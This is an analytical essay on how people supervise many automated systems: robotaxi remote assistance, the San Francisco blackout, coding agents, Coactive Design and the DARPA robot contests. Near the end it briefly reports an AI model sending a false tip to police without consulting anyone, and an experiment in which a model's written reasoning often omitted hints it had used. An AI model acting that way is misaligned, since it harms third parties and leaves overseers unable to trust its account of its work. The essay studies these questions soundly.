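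Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, an average of 264 seconds compared with 35 seconds in a queue. Allowing for waiting lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 per cent with the software that fired by itself, and by up to 67 per cent with less effective designs. People struggled most with the version that recommended changes, because they spent so long perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the study shows how a tool meant to reduce a supervisor's workload can draw attention away from the machines.

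*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes an earlier experiment in which people redirected Tomahawk missiles in flight. They did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with eight or 12, even though they only made high-level plans and did not steer the missiles. Studies of air traffic control found a similar limit.

### How 46 cars become eight

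A robotaxi company that usually has plenty of agents can have too few when its cars request help more often. If each car requests help every 30 minutes and an agent takes 40 seconds to handle a request, fan-out is 1 + 1,800/40, or 46, and 70 agents can serve 3,220 cars. If each car requests help every five minutes instead, fan-out falls to 1 + 300/40, or 8.5, and the same 70 agents, working just as fast, can serve only about 600 cars.

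Even the figure of 46 is too high for planning, because it leaves the agents no idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. To stay below that level, each agent could supervise about 32 cars, or 2,250 for the team. By their formula, a 20-second wait per request would also cut the fan-out from 46 to 31.

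Requests that arrive together cause more trouble than a high average rate. Suppose 2,000 cars on the road send about 65 requests a minute, and the 70 agents can answer 105. If the cars need help for unrelated reasons, the number of requests per minute has a standard deviation of about eight (the square root of 65). More than 105 requests in a minute would be about five standard deviations above the average, so a long queue should almost never form.

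Suppose the power fails, and 600 of these cars each send a request from a dark traffic light within the same five minutes. That is less than one per cent of a normal day's requests, but they arrive at 120 a minute, on top of about 47 a minute from the other cars. The backlog grows by about 60 a minute, so after five minutes about 300 cars are waiting, the last of which will wait about three minutes.

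These cars are waiting at junctions, where a three-minute wait does more harm than it would in a quiet side street. They slow the traffic around them, which can put other cars in odd situations and lead to more requests. The company would need 111 agents to answer every request as it arrived, but only about 43 would be busy in normal conditions. Most companies wouldn't pay for that many agents, so they need another way to stop requests from piling up.

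### Cars that call for help

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a company post from February, says that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but the true ratio is lower because the whole fleet is never on the road at once. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week at the time. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride on average. The cars must therefore be doing nearly all of the driving without help, however often they request it.

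Agents see a scene only when a car sends a request, as in the Austin school-bus case, so they avoid the tedium of a long watch. The requests should also remove most of the waiting that occurred when Cummings and Mitchell's operators failed to notice a problem. But the car now has to detect that it needs help. If its software mistakes a highway patrol roadblock for slow traffic, nothing prompts it to send a request, and nobody is watching to catch the mistake.

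Developers have to choose a threshold for how uncertain a car must be before it sends a request. Lowering the threshold so that a car sends a request every 15 minutes instead of every 30 reduces the fan-out in the example from 46 to 23.5. Raising it reduces the number of agents needed, but the car will act on more of its misjudgements. A company trying to cut costs therefore has a reason to raise the threshold. To an outsider, a falling number of agents per car could mean either that the software has improved or that the company has raised the threshold.

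A vehicle also has to stay safe if nobody answers its request for help. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of seven companies' replies to Senator Edward Markey, says that a driverless Aurora truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's reply says that its cars often send a request even when they could confidently continue, and that they settle most questions themselves before an agent responds. The cars therefore don't have to wait for the agents, as long as they are allowed to go ahead without an answer.

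### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But they sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and stayed stopped until someone answered.

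Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that the first lights went out around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and together they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 per cent of these stops the car drove on by itself, and in the remaining cases people had to go and move it.

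The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports "over 1500" stalled robotaxis in its summary of a 2 March 2026 city hearing, but the figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The effects were still serious. SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed the hotline, so the overload that stranded the cars also held up the people trying to get them moved.

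Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service began. An agent can easily check every dark junction when a city has 20 cars, but when it has several hundred, the checks can make the streets more dangerous even if they make each car safer.

A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require releasing certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. An agent who answers the next request in the queue might free a car in the middle of the jam while the one at the front still waits.

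Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information, so they send fewer requests. One instruction can then replace hundreds of separate answers, much as Ferrell and Sheridan's larger commands saved time with a distant robot arm. This is probably better than employing dozens of extra agents for a rare blackout, but a mistaken instruction could now affect every car in the area.

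Bilal Mahmood, the city legislator who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to bring in many more staff during an emergency. Extra staff make most sense for the hotline, because a fire crew with a blocked street needs to talk to someone. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that a Waymo manager admitted at the hearing that "we did not perform well" and said the company now keeps a line open to the city during large events.

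The company could also have taken its cars off the road sooner. It told the hearing that it had held off suspending the service so that riders could finish their trips. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This limits the queue whatever the cause, so it could help in an emergency the cars aren't programmed to recognise.

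### What the companies would not disclose

Nobody outside these companies can calculate their real fan-out. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo refused in January to say how many cars had stalled. Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later, but at the March hearing it declined to give the ratio of agents to cars in operation. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their agents help, according to his office.

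Some of them gave reasons. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said the numbers could mislead because companies do not measure this in a standard way. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and argued that a raw count is not very informative, because its cars resolve most of their questions without an answer. That objection to raw counts is reasonable, but Waymo also withheld the share of sessions that changed the car's plan, which Markey had requested and which would exclude questions the car resolved itself.

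The company Motional said that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now. This suggests that its software has become much better at passing obstacles, but we can't tell from these percentages whether the total number of requests has fallen.

Markey was especially concerned about Tesla, because its agents can drive a car remotely. Tesla described this in its reply as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An agent can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo said it does not use remote driving. It has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but its staff have used it only in training.

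Remote driving changes the supervisor's job, even at low speeds. An agent driving one car cannot help another, so fan-out falls to one until they finish. Connection delays also matter more. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time, enough to hit someone who steps out in front of it.

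The report also criticises the delays in remote assistance, which ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300 across the companies that gave figures. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. About half of its agents are in the Philippines and hold local driving licences. No other company in the investigation uses overseas agents. Markey is right that no federal standard limits the delay, but an extra tenth of a second hardly matters when the car is stationary, as it was in Austin. The cars in San Francisco waited for minutes because the agents were busy. It matters more that the companies refused to say how often their agents step in.

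Cummings, who had worked on fan-out nearly 20 years earlier, said the blackout showed that remote operation needs regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Rogers's *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (2026) describes a bill in Washington, DC, that would let the city set a ratio of remote operators to vehicles and limit the operators' hours. A ratio is easy to check, but the right one changes with conditions. In the earlier example, 70 agents were enough for 3,220 cars at one moment and for only 600 at the next. The right ratio may also change as a company expands, because cars in unfamiliar places are likely to need more help. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for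 as the company expands to more cities.

Regulators could instead set a maximum response time and make companies prove, in a simulated surge, that they can meet it. A federal bill introduced in July, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would set national standards to stop driverless vehicles from getting in the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

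### One engineer and many software agents

Software engineers now face the same problem with AI agents. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how one engineer supervising Claude had translated Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days. A person would have to read about 2,000 lines an hour, day and night, to get through that much code in the same time. Nobody can review code properly at that speed, so most of the checking had to be automatic.

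A translation like this suits automatic checking unusually well. The new program should behave like the old one, so tests can compare the two. The compiler for Rust, the new language, also rejects many kinds of memory error before the program runs. The engineer can concentrate on dividing up the work, setting rules for the translation and deciding which test failures matter. If the same mistake turns up in many files, correcting the rule is better than fixing each file. A new product has no older version to compare it with, so the engineer has to judge much more of it directly. Sumner's company also belongs to Anthropic, which has an interest in a success story for Claude.

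Review time limits how many agents an engineer can use. If an agent works for 30 minutes and its change takes ten minutes to review, fan-out is 1 + 30/10, or four. If the engineer starts eight agents, each spends 30 minutes working, ten under review and 40 waiting in every 80-minute cycle, and adding more agents only lengthens the wait.

More capable coding agents do not necessarily let one person supervise more of them. An agent that can work alone for three hours may produce six times as much code, which takes an hour to review, so fan-out is still four. Robotaxis are different, because a human operator can answer a question about a blocked lane in the same few seconds whether the car has driven one mile or 20. For software, fan-out rises only if review time grows more slowly than the amount of work, which can happen because the tests are good or because the reviewer reads carelessly.

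With coding agents, careless review is a bigger danger than idle time, because an idle agent does not block an ambulance as a stopped driverless car can. An engineer who cuts each review from ten minutes to five can supervise seven agents instead of four, but may not find out for months what they missed in review.

Studies of programmers suggest that reviewing has become a bottleneck. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams with heavy AI use merged 98 per cent more changes into their code than teams that used it less, but their reviews took 91 per cent longer. Teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that AI caused the delays, but we would expect longer reviews if AI speeds up writing code but not reading it.

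In a randomised experiment by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. They spent less time writing code and more time giving instructions, waiting and reviewing. Agents have since improved so much that the slowdown is no guide to current performance. The change in how programmers spent their time is more likely to have lasted, since programmers with better agents have even less reason to write code by hand.

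Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into four parts that also describe this engineer's day: choosing which machine needs attention, remembering what it was doing, deciding what to do about the problem, and giving the command. They found that giving commands was a minor part of handling several robots. An engineer whose eight agents are building eight unrelated features has to recall a different problem every ten minutes. The files in a translation all follow the same rules, so an engineer supervising one has less to remember and can probably handle more agents.

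Coding agents can also go wrong together, as the robotaxis did. If they all run on the same model and follow the same instructions, one ambiguous rule can put the same mistake into dozens of files in an afternoon. Repetition makes the mistake easier to find, though. An engineer who reads ten files out of 100 has about a 98 per cent chance of coming across a mistake that affects 30 of the 100, but only a 10 per cent chance if it affects a single file.

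## Designing machines that people can work with

Supervisors lose time and make mistakes when they have to guess what a machine is doing, what it will do next or how to redirect it. Designers can reduce the guessing by making the machine observable, predictable and directable. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned these qualities into a procedure for working out what a particular machine needs. Other researchers have studied how control should pass between person and machine, or whether explanations of the machine's behaviour help. The evidence is much better for some of these remedies than for others.

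### What a person needs from the machine

A machine is observable if people can see the parts of its state that affect their decisions. An "autopilot on" light is a poor display because it looks the same in smooth flight and after an engine failure. On the China Airlines 747 that rolled over in 1985, a message such as "wheel 22 degrees from centre, usually 2" (the numbers are invented) would have shown the crew how much the autopilot was compensating before they disconnected it.

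People can plan around a machine if they can foresee its next action. Robot operators at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) could drag a virtual arm to where they wanted the real one to go. Before the real arm moved, the virtual one turned green if the real arm could reach that position and red if it could not. The question that a Waymo car sent about the school bus in Austin was poor by comparison, because the recipient could not tell from its wording what the car would do if the answer was no.

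How easily people can direct a system can depend on its algorithm as much as on its screen. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) describes planning software that NASA introduced in 2002 for its Mars rovers. Engineers entered several hundred activities and their constraints, then pressed a button marked "Plan All". The software returned a plan that fitted in as much science as possible, but it had rearranged everything. The engineers found the plan extremely hard to check or change. They called the software "the blender" and asked for a way to pin activities in place.

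Interface designers who watched the engineers at work decided that pins would not solve the problem. They worked with the software's developers on a new algorithm that improved the plan while changing the engineers' choices as little as possible. The engineers could then produce plans much faster than anyone had expected, and later Mars missions and the International Space Station also used the software.

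Johnson and Bradshaw's group want designers to provide enough of each quality to support the work, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They also apply all three qualities in both directions between person and machine. For example, a robot that pauses for approval needs some way to detect that the operator has answered.

### Coactive Design, step by step

In 2011 Johnson and colleagues complained that levels of autonomy give designers too little guidance. A system with an approval button is at level five whether or not the person pressing it can see the computer's reasons and how confident it is. Coactive Design starts from the task instead:

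1. Break the work into steps, and list the sensing, knowledge, decisions and actions that each step requires.
2. For each step, assess who could perform it and who could support them. Then swap the roles and assess it again.
3. Find the dependencies. A hard dependency means the step cannot happen without help, while a soft one means that help would make it faster or more reliable.
4. Choose which dependencies to support, and work out what each party must see, foresee and be able to change.
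5. Build something that meets those requirements, then check whether it has upset any other step.

The assessments are colour-coded. A performer is marked green if able to do the step, yellow if not fully reliable, orange if able to do only part of it, and red if unable to do it. A supporter is marked green if help could save time, yellow if it could improve reliability, orange if the performer cannot do the step without it, and red if the supporter cannot help.

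Here is how the table might look for a robot that has to open a door in a damaged building while its operator watches from elsewhere:

| Step | Robot performs | Operator supports | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to open the door | Orange: detects a closed door, but not whether firefighters want it shut | Orange: asks the firefighters | The robot reports that it is waiting, and the operator can answer yes, no or later |
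| Find the handle | Yellow: sometimes picks out a hinge | Yellow: recognises a handle at once | The operator sees the robot's guess on the camera picture and can drag it to the right place |
| Keep its balance | Green | Red: the picture arrives too late | A reliable balance controller, because nobody can help in mid-step |
| Grip the handle | Yellow: cannot confirm its own grip | Yellow: can check from another angle | The robot pauses after closing its hand, and the operator can approve, adjust or retry |
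| Push the door open | Green | Green: may know which way it swings | The operator sees which way the robot will push and can reverse it |

The requirements come from comparing the two middle columns. In the fourth row, the robot cannot confirm its own grip, so the operator needs a view of its hand, a warning before the robot pushes, and a way to make it try again. The third row shows where the team should focus its engineering effort.

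Step five matters because improving one row can ruin another. If the team records the whole sequence and plays it back to save time, the robot will no longer pause after gripping the handle. It may then push the door with an empty hand.

### The DARPA contests

IHMC made this mistake while preparing for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a series of contests in which a US defence research agency tested robots for use in disasters. In the first contest, in 2013, each team operated a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a pipe.

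The IHMC team recorded a successful attempt at grasping and lifting the hose as a script, or fixed sequence of movements. The script kept failing when replayed because the robot could not check its own grip. Playing it one step at a time let the operator check the grip, but the operator still had to start again if the grip was bad. The final version let the operator change, repeat or skip any step.

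In the contest, the team used an average of ten scripts in each of its five hose runs, and half of the scripts needed no intervention. Eight of the 50 scripts failed even with the operator's help, but the team recovered every time. If a single failure had ended a run, the chance of getting through ten scripts at that 16 per cent failure rate would have been 0.84¹⁰, or about 17 per cent.

Rarely used controls also proved valuable. Operators gave 99 per cent of their arm commands through the virtual arm, but three of the five runs would have failed if they had not also been able to move individual joints.

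The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) won the earlier, simulated contest of the DARPA Robotics Challenge with 52 points out of 60, while the second and third teams scored 39 and 34. The runner-up's robot fell 12 times, as did IHMC's, so steadier walking is unlikely to explain the whole lead. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) describes the later contests, which used real robots. The team came second in both the Trials and the 2015 Finals, where it completed all eight tasks in just over 50 minutes. Only three of the 23 finalists completed all eight, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication.

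These results show that a team can use Coactive Design to build a very good system under a tight deadline, but not how much of the success came from the method. IHMC also had strong walking software, and its operators practised several times a day for the last few weeks. In the Finals, a co-pilot used a checklist of past mistakes to stop the main operator from repeating them. Johnson and Bradshaw's group accept that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method.

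TRACLabs kept its operator in the loop as much as possible but won none of the three DARPA Robotics Challenge contests, placing fourth, sixth and ninth. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues from a rival team, reports that each of the top six teams in the Finals made at least one major operator error that caused a fall, a long delay or a failed task. It concludes that research on interaction between people and robots would improve performance more cheaply than any other research.

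The ranking would have changed if the contest had penalised robots that needed rescuing. Of the teams that attempted every task, Atkeson and colleagues name only two whose robots might have survived both days without physical help. The two include their own team but not IHMC. Their team's software detected when the robot was pushing itself off balance and froze it, which gave the remote operator time to recover.

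Outside evaluators compared the teams more systematically in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017). They found that teams tended to do better if they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's and combined data from several sensors into views the operator could change. Boston Engineering (2022) also emphasises training, operating technique and trying out movements in simulation first. These findings reasonably support the kind of interface IHMC built, but the teams also differed in software, training and often robots, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause. To test the method itself, researchers would have to give it to some design teams and withhold it from others.

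### Estimating the coordination before building the robot

A Coactive Design table can show that an operator has to check a robot's path, but not how often. In *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, IJtsma and Hargis (2026) try to work this out while the robot is still a concept. They represent the work as a network of functions, such as planning a path, and resources, such as the obstacle map used for planning.

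Each link between a resource and a function can have an age limit. If the robot needs a path that is no more than 20 seconds old and the current one is 25 seconds old, the simulation plans a new path before the robot moves on, and may have to update the obstacle map first. The simulation counts an exchange whenever the person or the robot uses information that the other last updated.

IJtsma and Hargis simulated a robot crossing debris in a damaged nuclear plant. In 135 runs, they tested 15 limits on how old the robot's path could be and nine planning distances. If the age limit was too loose, the robot followed an old path into unsafe areas. The operator did unnecessary work when the limit was too strict. Planning further ahead reduced the number of exchanges needed between the robot and operator. A robot moving at 0.2 metres a second uses up a five-metre plan in 25 seconds, but a 15-metre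 plan lasts for 75. Better sensors that allow longer plans could therefore save the operator work even if the robot's software stayed the same.

The network also suggests which divisions of work to avoid. By the measure used, coordination was most demanding when the operator planned the path while the robot located itself and the obstacles. It was easiest when the operator located both the robot and the obstacles, whether or not the operator also planned the path. This is a problem for supervisory control, in which the person usually plans and the machine handles the details.

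In the simulation, the person and the robot act instantly and never make mistakes. A design that requires too much coordination there will almost certainly require too much in reality, but a design that looks manageable in the simulation may still prove unmanageable in practice. IJtsma and Hargis have applied the framework to only one case, and nobody has tested whether it helps designers build better systems.

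### Calling plays and shifting the workload

In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that supervisors should be able to delegate to machines the way a quarterback in American football delegates to teammates. The quarterback calls a play by name, and the other ten players know roughly what to do. A supervisor with four drones could call "search the north field" and either leave the details to the software or specify which drones to use, the height and the time limit.

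Miller and Parasuraman thought that delegating more of the details saves the supervisor work but makes the machine less predictable. A supervisor using plays can choose how much to delegate each time. In experiments they and their colleagues published in 2005, people directed up to eight robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants generally did better when they could use both plays and direct commands than when they could use only one.

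Plays are most useful for situations that recur. Nobody will have written one for a new event, which is when a supervisor may most need help. Calling a play also takes attention, which a busy supervisor may not have.

Adaptive automation gives the machine more of the work when it detects that the person is overloaded, so the person doesn't have to ask for help. In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell used measures such as brain activity to detect high workload in people operating simulated drones. Help improved performance more when it came at those moments than at random ones, and more still when the researchers set the workload threshold separately for each person.

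Shifting work from the machine back to people can help too. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman and two colleagues gave participants back a monitoring task for a short period in the middle of a session. Participants were better at catching the automation's failures afterwards.

A simple workload rule can make a task switch back and forth between the operator and the machine. Suppose the machine takes over a task when the operator is busy more than 70 per cent of the time, and returns it when the figure falls below that. If an operator is busy 80 per cent of the time and the task takes up 25 per cent of their time, handing it over reduces their workload to 55 per cent. The machine then immediately returns the task, which raises their workload to 80 per cent again. The designer can prevent this by having the machine return the task only when the operator's workload is below 45 per cent, so that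 it rises to no more than 70.

Even a stable rule shifts tasks between the operator and the machine without a command from the operator. Airline pilots already had trouble with autopilots that changed mode by themselves. Plays avoid this problem because the operator starts every change, so they are the better choice when there is time to give an instruction. Automatic shifts are easier to justify when the operator may be too busy to ask and the consequences of a surprise are small.

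### Sharing the steering wheel

With plays and adaptive automation, either the person or the machine usually handles a task at any given moment. Sheridan and Verplank called this trading control, as distinct from sharing control, in which both work on the same task at the same time. In a car with shared control, for example, a motor can apply a gentle force to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. The driver feels where the software is steering and can push back without switching it off.

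de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, grew out of a debate that they had staged for their students for ten years. David Abbink argues for sharing control as long as drivers remain responsible for what the car does. He thinks they will stay alert and keep their skills if they have to keep steering. In one simulator experiment, a sensor failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who were sharing control stayed on the road, while all of those who had handed over control left it.

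Joost de Winter replies that such a failure at such a moment is rare, and that sharing control barely improves ordinary driving. In one study, drivers on a narrow road averaged 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering alone and 7.4 centimetres with shared control. They also drove faster with shared control, at 113 km/h instead of 106. The researchers could prevent this by weakening the steering force at high speeds. The wheel also resists a driver who tries to change lanes while the software is steering to stay in the lane.

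His strongest evidence is an experiment on steering around a pedestrian. He calculates that if the software steered correctly in 99 per cent of 1,000 such emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the rest, full automation would cause ten collisions, compared with 55 for strong shared control and 228 for weak shared control. Shared control leads to more collisions because drivers often fail to steer or steer the wrong way.

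The calculation leaves out driving between emergencies, when the same software might swerve to avoid something that isn't there. In the experiment, full automation disconnected the steering wheel, so a driver could not have resisted a false swerve. De Winter makes a good case for automatic steering when a collision is otherwise certain, but a much weaker one for giving the software sole control of the wheel on an ordinary journey.

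After weighing their arguments, Bastiaan Petermeijer proposes that the driver and car trade control on simple roads, where the car can give plenty of warning, and share it where the software's limits are harder to predict. He also notes that there is little evidence for Abbink's main claim. Drivers may still be thinking about something else when they have both hands on the wheel.

Petermeijer's rule is sensible for a car that needs its driver, but the type of road is a poor long-term guide. He expected that drivers would have to switch off even shared control in busy city centres, but Waymo's cars now drive in some of them with nobody at the wheel. Sharing control also keeps one person occupied with one vehicle, so it is no use to a company that wants each worker to supervise 40 vehicles.

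### When explanations help

Several experiments have tested whether people supervise a machine better if it displays its state or the reasons for its actions. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues had 59 drivers use a simulated automated car in snow, and gave some of them a continuous display of the uncertainty in the car's ability to drive itself. Those drivers took control faster than the others when needed, even though they spent more time looking away from the road.

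The extra information can also add work. In a 2019 simulator study, Alexander Kunze and colleagues showed drivers the car's uncertainty as a number and a stylised heartbeat. Takeovers became safer, but the drivers' workload increased and they did worse on the other task they had been given. Workload did not increase in a 2016 study by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, in which people chose between plans that software had recommended for a group of uncrewed vehicles. They chose better when the software showed its reasoning and uncertainty, and they took no longer to decide. People choosing between plans have a reason to read an explanation, whereas drivers must divide their attention between the display and whatever else they are doing.

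Explanations have been less successful at helping people catch a machine's mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats using a statistical model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its answers, but they were no better at recognising its large mistakes, and sometimes worse, apparently because they had too much to look at.

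In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested AI explanations on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. People working with the AI did no better when it explained its answers than when it only displayed its confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

An explanation can seem to help people when it only persuades them to accept more of an AI's answers. Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and an explanation raises the share that people accept from 80 per cent to 90, whether the answers are right or wrong. People now accept 81 right answers instead of 72, so the overall score improves, but they reject only one of the ten wrong answers instead of two. Tests of explanations for supervisors should therefore measure how many errors the explanations help supervisors catch, as well as the total score.

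The more successful displays showed people when to pay attention. A long justification gives them more to check, and they may have no independent way to check it. A pilot can compare an unusual steering correction with the weather outside, but someone pricing a flat may have only the model's own figures.

### Whether to call it a teammate

Johnson and Vera want developers to give AI "teaming intelligence", meaning the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing how people and machines depend on each other. They argue that more capable machines need more of it. Their cautionary example is the US Navy's littoral combat ship, whose automation cut the crew to about a third of a frigate's. Each sailor needed 18 months of training instead of six, and the ship could achieve only about a third of a frigate's missions. On those figures, the Navy got no more out of each sailor and paid more to train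 them. The ships also had serious engine trouble, so poor teamwork cannot explain all of their problems.

In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass challenged the idea of robots as teammates. They argued that robots lack a sense of self and the humanlike mental models that team members use to understand one another, so people may not trust them and may reject them as teammates. They wanted designers to consider other ways for people and robots to work together.

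Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to calling machines "teammates". He argues in his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI* that designers who imitate a human colleague neglect what computers do differently, such as searching huge databases and reading many sensors at once. He prefers "supertools" that combine a lot of automation with a lot of human control. He also argues that people should remain responsible for the results, and that calling the machine a teammate can obscure that.

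Much of this dispute is about the word "teammate". The algorithm that replaced NASA's "blender" is one of Johnson and Vera's best examples of teaming, but Shneiderman could equally call it a good tool. Both sides would approve of it because engineers could understand and change the plan. They differ in practice over responsibility, where Shneiderman has the better case, because an organisation can too easily blame a "teammate" for a decision that one of its managers should answer for.

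Johnson and Vera also overestimated how much teamwork a machine would need to succeed. In 2019 they thought Tesla's approach was better than Waymo's because Tesla designed its driver assistance around an active driver, while Waymo treated people as passive passengers. They pointed out that Tesla's cars were on sale and Waymo had no commercial product. Waymo has since built a large taxi service whose passengers do none of the driving. Waymo reduced the need for teamwork inside the car, though it still has to coordinate with remote staff, fire crews and school bus drivers.

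### Agents that ask before they act

Johnson and Vera wrote that a two-year-old is better at teamwork than the machines of 2019, and that few AI systems could ask questions, take instruction or give explanations. Software agents can now do all three, and can set out a plan before they start. IHMC's engineers had to build a way to pause, correct and resume each of their robot's behaviours, but the user of a coding agent can often do the same by typing a sentence.

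Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as its users interrupted it. This is good evidence that the agent does some of the coordination work that older machines left to people. It does not establish that the agent asked the right questions or asked before doing something harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 could have asked someone before it sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July.

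A machine that states its plan can still be hard to observe. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into exam questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, but the experiment is a good reason to check the files an agent changed or the messages it sent, as well as reading its account of what it did.

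Questions take up the supervisor's time, so an agent that asks about everything is hard to work with. Suppose an interruption takes five minutes of an engineer's time and a wrong guess would waste an hour. The agent should ask if its chance of guessing wrong is above 5/60, or about 8 per cent. If a wrong guess would destroy a 40-hour week's work, it should ask if that chance is above about 0.2 per cent. An agent can follow this rule only if it can estimate its own chance of error, and at 0.2 per cent even slight overconfidence would stop it from asking.
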